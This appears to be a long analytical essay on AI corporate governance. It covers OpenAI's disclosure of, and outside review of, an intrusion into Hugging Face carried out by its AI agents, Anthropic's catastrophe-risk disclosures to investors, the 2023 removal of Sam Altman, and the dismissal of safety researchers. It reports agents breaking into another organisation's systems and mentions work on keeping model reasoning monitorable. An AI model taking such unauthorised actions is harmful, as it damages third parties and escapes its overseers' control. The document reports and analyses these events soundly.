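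But these corrections did little damage, because OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary. Waiting for complete findings would have meant saying nothing for at least five weeks while Hugging Face, which had already announced the break-in, looked for the culprit. The case for waiting is stronger when a company does not yet know whether its models were involved, because a false confession could mislead the victim's investigators.

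Lawyers often advise companies not to disclose a problem because an admission can become evidence in a lawsuit, but silence can also lead to a costly lawsuit. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its lawyers warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and the company said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the fault that October. Shareholders sued Google's parent, Alphabet, which had told investors that such problems might occur without mentioning that one already had. A federal appeals court allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

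Public trust is harder to weigh. If Reuters reports an incident that a company has known about for weeks, people will wonder what else the company has kept quiet. But a company that announces every minor incident may lead people to ignore its announcements, or frighten them about events that did no harm. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could have either effect, depending on how serious the cases turn out to be.

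Many of these disagreements shrink if the board votes separately on what to tell each audience. Directors who are split over a public statement may all agree to warn the victim today and give regulators a confidential report this week. They can then argue about the public version, where trade secrets, attackers and lawsuits matter most. If the board holds a single vote on whether to disclose, objections to publishing the details can delay a warning that nobody opposes.

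### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI brought in two nonprofits as outside assessors, meaning independent organisations with access to a developer's models, records or staff. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

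People inside OpenAI had disagreed about how much the reviewers should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, said he had warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

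At first, OpenAI gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers reported that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller one. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They traced a random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. Korbak's concern seems to have been justified for the first visit but much less so by the third.

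The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which the company had locked away. The three of them also had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They warned that the agents often made mistakes, some of which the reviewers had probably missed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version of the reviewers' report, except the general scope and terms of the review. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some figures and part of the name that one agent had given itself. The reviewers stated at the top of their report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

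That statement is useful because it tells readers whether the missing material matters without revealing it, though they still have to trust the people who wrote the statement. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. The reviewers stood by their conclusions but admitted that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

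The limits on what the reviewers could investigate matter more than the redactions. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed not to assess the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. They could therefore explain in great detail what the agents did, but not why people at OpenAI let the tests continue. For that, the public has only OpenAI's account and what employees have told journalists.

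A board can avoid some of this by deciding separately what to withhold from each audience. Outside assessors can see trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement even if the public cannot. The board should also state a reason and set a review date for each item it withholds from the public. It can release details of a software flaw once customers have installed the fix, and keep an affected organisation's name private for as long as that organisation wants. OpenAI does roughly the latter. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that the company generally withholds names but leaves the third parties it notifies free to identify themselves.

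### Who approved OpenAI's statements

OpenAI mentioned its board's Safety and Security Committee from the start, announcing on 21 July that the committee was overseeing its review and that staff were regularly briefing it on new security controls and their effects. A week later, the company said it would take the completed review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group. In the August report, OpenAI said the investigation and repairs were subject to review through its established safety governance.

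These descriptions do not show whether the committee approved the disclosures or only heard about them, or whether any member wanted to disclose more, or sooner. The first statement lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so no individual is publicly responsible for it.

OpenAI acknowledged that its rules on who decides needed work, and in August it promised to clarify who can pause a test, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. A company should write these rules down before an incident, because otherwise the people who work them out during one may be those whose decisions are in question. It would be reasonable to let the head of security send notices to victims without waiting for anyone, and to require a director's approval only for withholding one.

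### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

A company that sells shares to the public also has to disclose risks that have not yet led to an incident. In the United States, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Investors can sue over anything in the prospectus that is materially false or misleading.

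Just before Anthropic filed, its researchers described the risks bluntly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considered the risk from current models low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

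State of AI published *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) that day, about three weeks before it expected the prospectus. It predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger as ordinary business risks, such as regulation, reputational damage and lawsuits. Readers can test that prediction by checking whether the prospectus includes Hubinger's statement that there is no plan. The statement is more informative than his 10% estimate because the lack of a plan is a fact about the company, not a personal guess about the future.

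There is a reasonable argument for the translation. Human extinction would wipe out every investment, so the risk gives investors no reason to buy another company's shares instead. The risks that distinguish Anthropic financially are that governments might restrict its products, victims might sue it, or it might hold back a profitable model because it believes its own warnings. Investors need to know about all three, but the last makes little sense unless the company also tells them how seriously it takes the danger.

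Securities law also affects when a company must disclose internal dissent. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company that states an opinion to investors does not have to reveal every disagreement behind it. The court gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues have approved it. But even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

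If Anthropic told investors that it believed its approach to safety was adequate, it probably wouldn't need to mention a new recruit's objection. Hubinger is in a different position because he runs the work that the opinion would be about. His public comments may reduce the legal problem, since investors could read them, but a company would be unwise to rely on its employees' posts to supply what its prospectus leaves out.

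State of AI also argued that talking about extinction had almost no downside for Anthropic until it had to file. This slightly overstates the case, because since January 2026 SB 53 has banned developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as filings, and it applies both to exaggerating a company's safety and to hiding a danger.

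### A director who objects to a filing

If a director thinks a draft prospectus plays down what the company's own researchers believe, the most useful response is to propose a different sentence. Company lawyers normally keep evidence for the claims in a prospectus, and the director can ask to see it for the disputed passage and to hear from the researchers directly. Colleagues who would resist a general complaint about honesty may accept new wording, especially if their own liability depends on it.

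If that fails, the director can refuse to sign. Under section 6 of the Securities Act of 1933, a registration statement must be signed by the company, its chief executive, its senior finance officers and a majority of its board. Four signatures are enough on a board of six or seven, so one refusal cannot stop the filing. Stopping it would take three refusals on a board of six and four on a board of seven. Anyone who compares the signature page with the list of directors can see that a signature is missing, but can't tell whether the director refused or was simply travelling.

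Refusing to sign does not protect the director from lawsuits either, because Section 11 of the same act makes every director liable for a misleading registration statement. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. A director who refused to sign because it was misleading has more or less given up that defence.

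To escape liability, the director has to resign or stop acting as a director before the registration statement takes effect, and tell both the company and the SEC in writing that they will not be responsible for it. This has far more effect than withholding a signature, because the SEC's staff would learn of the objection before investors could buy shares, and the company would have to amend a prospectus that still named the director. Leaving also removes the objector from the board just as the company gains thousands of new shareholders. A director who thinks the wording is too mild but not misleading would probably do more good by signing, recording the disagreement in the minutes and pressing for better wording in the next annual report.

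A majority of directors must sign that annual report too. The short filing that a listed company makes after a cybersecurity incident needs only an authorised officer's signature, and managers can prepare it in four days without a board vote. A director who wants a say in it has to arrange that beforehand, for example by getting the board to agree that the chair of its safety committee will see every draft filing and every decision that an incident is too minor to report.

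## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. The four directors had voted to dismiss Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, not because of a decision about whether to release a model. Directors who can't believe the chief executive have little basis for judging a release or any other decision.

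Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. Most of the people involved in Altman's removal testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, some of them on video. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The testimony is sworn, but the jury did not have to decide whom to believe, and no court has ruled on whether Altman misled his board.

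### Four votes out of six

Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

The board had shrunk in 2023 when several directors left. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. He said the removal had not been feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

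Under Delaware's default rules, a quorum of a six-member board is four directors, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo needed Sutskever. The vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The full board was not unanimous, since Altman and Brockman, who did not vote, plainly opposed the decision.

Unlike directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, OpenAI's directors could also remove one another. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that they were the nonprofit's only members, so they alone could elect and remove directors. A majority could therefore expel the rest, and by the autumn of 2023 people on both sides were considering doing so.

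### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that, according to Toner's testimony, the decision to remove Altman began partly with Sutskever confiding in her about him. After several conversations, the three outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he was telling them. Sutskever thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

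Sutskever sent other board members a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the board's discussions. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

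Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported.

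OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about several passages in the memo, which turned out to be poorly checked. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, again on Murati's word and without asking Brockman. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. When the lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

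Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues. He didn't know whether they had, and he didn't recall discussing it with the other directors. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

The accusations may still be true. Screenshots show what people wrote, and Murati was well placed to see how Altman treated his executives. But many of the incidents really had only one witness, even though Murati, Sutskever and the three other directors look like five. The four directors were in much the same position as the students who had to choose a president without pooling what each of them knew. Several people who were easy to reach knew parts of the story, but nobody seems to have asked them.

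### What the directors heard late

Some of the board's complaints did not depend on Murati. The directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, Toner said in an interview quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the board, although few people at the time expected ChatGPT to matter much.

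The next complaint concerned GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release, but Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before that review. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that OpenAI's directors did not know about the release beforehand and learned later that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval. She added that she had become used to OpenAI's board not being informed.

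Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the version released in India posed no significant risk. According to AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*, she objected because she wanted the company to follow its safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. Microsoft released that version, so the complaint against Altman is mainly about what he failed to tell his directors.

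The third case, GPT-4 Turbo, is the most serious and the least clear. Toner testified that OpenAI released the model in November 2023 without the safety board's review, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Sutskever's memo had a section accusing Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about the review. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one, though he had believed at the time that he knew. A director could have found out by asking the safety board.

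Musk's lawyers put the GPT-4 Turbo allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that no board could accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He assumed the lawyers' version of events was true, so his answer is not evidence for it. But he was right that a director can lose confidence in a chief executive over such conduct even if the model is harmless.

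Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, also testified that she had doubted Altman's candour. Her main example was a proposal that OpenAI buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. The example is weak because both men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis is also not a neutral witness, because she worked for Musk for years and has four children with him.

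### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her colleagues published a paper on AI safety. They mentioned criticism that OpenAI's safeguards were too easy to get around, and they presented the approach of its rival Anthropic more favorably. Altman told Toner that the paper worried him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time.

According to Toner, Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports an example from McCauley's testimony, in which she said Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go. This accusation is easier to check than most of those in Sutskever's memo, because the other director knew what Altman had said and McCauley knew whether it was true.

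Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Sutskever, like Altman, objected to the paper. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a thing. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

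Whether the paper was improper depends on what one thinks Toner's job was. Directors must keep the company's confidences, but the criticism she repeated was already public. A director of an ordinary company who praised a competitor in print during a government investigation would expect colleagues to object. But Toner sat on the board of a charity whose mission was safe AI, and she could reasonably think that comparing developers' safety practices served that mission. Altman was entitled to argue that she should leave the board, but not to misrepresent a colleague's views to get her removed. If he did, it was when the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

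### From Friday to Wednesday

The other directors told Altman he was fired on a video call at noon on the Friday. Their public statement said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, was told a few minutes before the announcement.

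McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were soon phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Saturday, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

That weekend, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said he did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

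OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse if Altman did not return, and that this would betray its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a charity for safe AI might have to close a dangerous business, and OpenAI had told its investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case. Her reply was alarming for people whose jobs and shares were at stake, especially since the board had given them no reason to think OpenAI's work was that dangerous.

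On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the directors insisted that removing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there and colleagues could join them.

By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

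Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable because they could move together to a company that had promised them work. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a salary and is easy to replace. The employees also had money at stake, since Thrive Capital, an investment firm campaigning for Altman's return, had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

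The number of signatures probably overstates how many employees trusted Altman. Campbell signed even though she worried about the company's direction. She told the jury she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Nobody knows how many others signed for the same reason.

Sutskever gave a similar explanation for changing sides. He thought the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" to save it. He denied having worried about losing his shares. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could keep Altman out without another vote. But they had lost the support of the colleague who knew the company best, and if the board still had six seats, they could no longer have held a valid meeting without him.

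### The settlement and the four directors

Under the settlement, Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, which he regained in March 2024. Brockman also returned to the company, but not to the board. Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo on the board. Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct (Meyer, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, 2023). Microsoft later gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

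Altman and Microsoft's executives had been texting about who should sit on the new board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used those words about Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion, and that the board was free to ignore it. Even if that is true, Altman should have had no part in discussing who the new directors would be, because they were going to oversee an investigation of him.

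Of the four who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Toner continued her research at Georgetown, and in May 2024 she and McCauley argued in The Economist against self-regulation. Sutskever left the board as part of the settlement. He left the company in May 2024, then founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since his departure.

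### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings.

According to the summary, the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The directors had been within their rights to dismiss him, but his conduct had not required it. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

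OpenAI did not publish the lawyers' full findings or the evidence behind them. The summary does not establish whether particular accusations were true. It leaves out what Altman told the directors about GPT-4 Turbo and whether he misled one of them about McCauley. It is therefore consistent with the directors losing trust in Altman either because he was dishonest or because they misunderstood him.

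Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence. The lawyers had interviewed him, but he felt too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The public is even less able to judge it, because it has only OpenAI's summary of its own lawyers' work. By contrast, the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in wrote their own report and could tell readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important.

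Toner partly agrees with people who cite the finding about product safety as proof that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. She has rejected the popular theory that a technical breakthrough frightened the board, and she testified that the reason was "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause. But several of her examples concern safety reviews. The directors could have thought every released model harmless and still worried about how they would learn of a harmful one.

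### Did commercial pressure defeat the board?

Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, so governments need to regulate. McCauley testified that she had joined in 2018 cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist investors.

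OpenAI's directors had complete legal control, and its investors had no vote. The directors still had to reinstate Altman within five days, because the investors could pay the staff to leave, the staff were willing to go, and nothing in OpenAI's charter could have prevented that.

It is harder to say how much of the pressure came from the profit motive. Some employees wanted to protect their shares, some admired Altman, and some, like Campbell, wanted to keep the company out of Microsoft's hands. The board also made mistakes that a more experienced one might have avoided, so its failure doesn't prove that every company's board would fail, even if OpenAI had the best structure on paper. The case is good evidence for the more modest claim that boards cannot *reliably* withstand such pressure, because a safeguard that works only when directors make no mistakes is not reliable.

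Taylor and Summers rejected this account in The Economist a few days after Toner and McCauley's article. They pointed out that the review had found no safety concern that made Altman's removal necessary, and said they had found him forthcoming and easy to work with. They also regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the lawyers had already examined.

Taylor and Summers had one advantage over Altman's critics, because they had seen the results of the whole investigation. But their good experience of Altman is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous directors. They had known him for about six months, and for most of that time he was under investigation or had just been through one. Any chief executive would be careful to keep the board informed at such a time. Two years later, McCauley testified that the old board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling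 us", and in sworn testimony Toner, Sutskever and Murati each described dishonesty by Altman. Taylor and Summers could answer much of this by publishing what the lawyers found.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter draw a lesson nearly opposite to Toner and McCauley's. They study companies that take investors' money but let "self-appointed mission guardians" overrule those investors. These guardians choose their own successors and answer only to themselves. Critics usually worry that the guardians will give in to investors and so do too little. Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also do too much, harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted, which the paper calls "double trouble."

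The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is their model case. Its independent directors settled their differences with its owner, Unilever, in private for about two decades. The directors then tried to end sales in Israel, but the attempt left the Israeli distributor with permanent rights instead of a licence that needed renewing.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in 2025, and the new parent company introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. Some of these events are still in dispute, and the former directors have gone to court over them. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

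Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the value of the investors' stakes, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, left to start competing companies. They doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis.

The comparison works less well for OpenAI than for Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's investors were in danger for five days but suffered no lasting loss, and the company was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. They had also been warned in writing, before they invested, that the mission came before profit and that they might lose their entire investment.

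Whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim depends on what that aim was. If they wanted a safer company, the move backfired if the crisis drove out people who cared about safety. Fried and Reiter say only that this may have happened, and they accept that the directors may have had other motives. Sutskever attributed his departure to a new research idea. If the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could believe, they failed, but they did not bring about the opposite. Keeping Altman would not have ensured a peaceful boardroom either, because he and Sutskever had been discussing Toner's departure. The reversal is much clearer at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors tried to end sales in Israel and made them permanent.

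The two groups of directors also lost for different reasons. Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers, and Unilever found a legal way around them. OpenAI's directors had full legal power. Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated", in contrast to the trustees at Anthropic, whom a large enough majority of stockholders can override. Microsoft did not need an override clause, because its offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff had the same effect in a weekend. People who design these structures tend to focus on who can vote directors out, but they should pay at least as much attention to whether the staff and computing power can move elsewhere.

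Even so, the paper is a useful counter to the common assumption among people who worry about AI that more independent directors with stronger powers must make a company safer. The OpenAI directors used the strongest power they had and ended up with less influence than before. But Fried and Reiter base their argument on only two failures, as they acknowledge, and Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked tolerably for twenty years before it failed.

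Fried and Reiter agree with Toner and McCauley on one practical matter, that regulators should not count on companies to install such guardians voluntarily. They expect one or two careful companies to achieve little while rivals without guardians take the business that the careful ones turn down.

### Would giving reasons have changed the outcome?

Nadella testified that he asked the directors what had prompted their phrase about candour and got no detail. He felt they could have told him about the incidents, as he was the chief executive of a company that had invested so much. "It was sort of amateur city, as far as I'm concerned," he said, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*.

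A fuller statement might not have saved the board's decision, because Nadella had strong reasons to want Altman back whatever the board told him. He had billions of dollars to protect, and within a day he had lawyers preparing a new place for OpenAI's staff to work. Two and a half years later, he also had good reason to remember himself as having been open to persuasion.

The directors' reasons would also have been hard to present, because a pattern that persuades people who have lived through it for years tends to look petty in a press release. The directors could have announced on the Friday that they learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, that nobody had warned them about the release of GPT-4 in India, and that Altman had misrepresented one director's views to another. Employees might well have replied that ChatGPT was a triumph, that the release in India did no harm, and that the rest was boardroom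 politics. Toner said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident.

The more damaging material had come from Murati. The directors could hardly have used it without exposing her as the source, and by Monday she was publicly asking for Altman's return. If they had published Sutskever's memo, Lightcap, Kwon and others could have contradicted any incorrect second-hand claims in it, and one serious error would have discredited the rest.

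A better public explanation would probably still have helped somewhat. Some employees signed the letter knowing almost nothing about why the board had acted, and a few concrete facts might have made them wait. The directors might also have negotiated a better settlement, such as one that included a promise to publish the investigation's findings. Keeping Altman out would have been much harder, because the directors needed Murati's open support and some assurance that Microsoft would not hire the staff, and no public statement could have secured either.

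The directors would have had to investigate before the vote. An outside lawyer could have interviewed the people named in the memo, established whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its review, and put the main accusations to Altman. The directors had an understandable reason not to do this. They had exactly the four votes they needed, so the plan would have failed if Altman had heard of the inquiry and won back Sutskever. Sutskever's change of heart three days after the vote suggests that this risk was real, but also that the majority was too fragile to be worth acting on.

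The board could have suspended Altman for a few weeks while lawyers investigated, which would have needed the same four votes as removing him. The directors could have said truthfully that they had received serious allegations from senior staff and did not yet know whether the allegations were true. Altman's supporters would still have been furious, and Microsoft might have made the same offer. But employees would have had less reason to threaten to leave, because the board would not yet have decided whether to remove him. The directors would also have had time to check how much of the memo was accurate.

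## Judging whether a dissenter was dismissed for dissent

If OpenAI dismisses a researcher who has fallen out with it over safety, it will rarely give the disagreement as the reason. It will cite mishandled information, bad conduct or poor work, and the reason it gives may be the true one. The researcher also lacks the support that Sam Altman had from OpenAI's staff and its largest investor, which got him his job back within days.

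Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, and a pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that is not the real one. Courts and investigators cannot observe a manager's motives, so they infer them from records and from how the company treated other people. They also have to allow for mixed motives, because a dissenter may have broken a rule and the company may also have wanted to dismiss them for dissenting.

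### What investigators look for

In 1971 Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio, called a radio station and told it about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board later declined to renew his contract, citing in writing both the call and obscene gestures he had made at students. The US Supreme Court held in 1977 that the Constitution protected the call, but that making it should not leave Doyle better off than if he had kept quiet. If the board would have let him go anyway, it had not violated his rights. Doyle lost because the lower courts decided that the board would have let him go even without the call.

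Many cases depend on why the employee was dismissed, so it matters who has to prove the reason. Under California's main whistleblower law, employees only need to show that protected reporting probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

An investigator also has to establish whether the person who made the decision knew about the dissent. An executive who knew nothing about it may have relied on a complaint from a manager who knew and resented it. The Supreme Court held in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) that an employer can be liable in such a case, so the investigator should find out where the complaint came from.

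The timing of a dismissal is easy to establish but can be misleading. A dismissal a week after a complaint looks more like retaliation than one 20 months later, but the employer may have been planning it before the complaint. The Supreme Court said in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that going ahead with an existing plan is not evidence of retaliation.

Reasons recorded at the time of the dismissal are useful because the company cannot later adjust them to fit what it has since found. If its explanation keeps changing or proves false, a court may infer that the company is hiding the real reason. But if a company dismisses an employee because it sincerely but wrongly believes they leaked a secret, it has made an unfair mistake rather than used a pretext to retaliate.

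The best evidence is often how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak inquiry finds 40 employees who sent disappearing messages to outsiders, 8 of whom had criticised the company. The company dismisses three of the 40, all critics. If criticism made no difference, the chance that all three would be critics would be (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or about 0.6%. The company could still have an innocent explanation, for example that the critics had discussed more sensitive subjects than the other 32.

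The severity of the penalty is also evidence. If a company usually gives a warning for an offence but dismisses a critic for it, the offence alone does not explain the dismissal.

### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and, before joining OpenAI, had helped write a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

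Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three wrote that she also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. A July petition that used the term had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

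They had also been outspoken in public, and the AI blogger thezvi collected some of their posts. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The events that led to the dismissals began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to the investigation republished by Hindustan Times.

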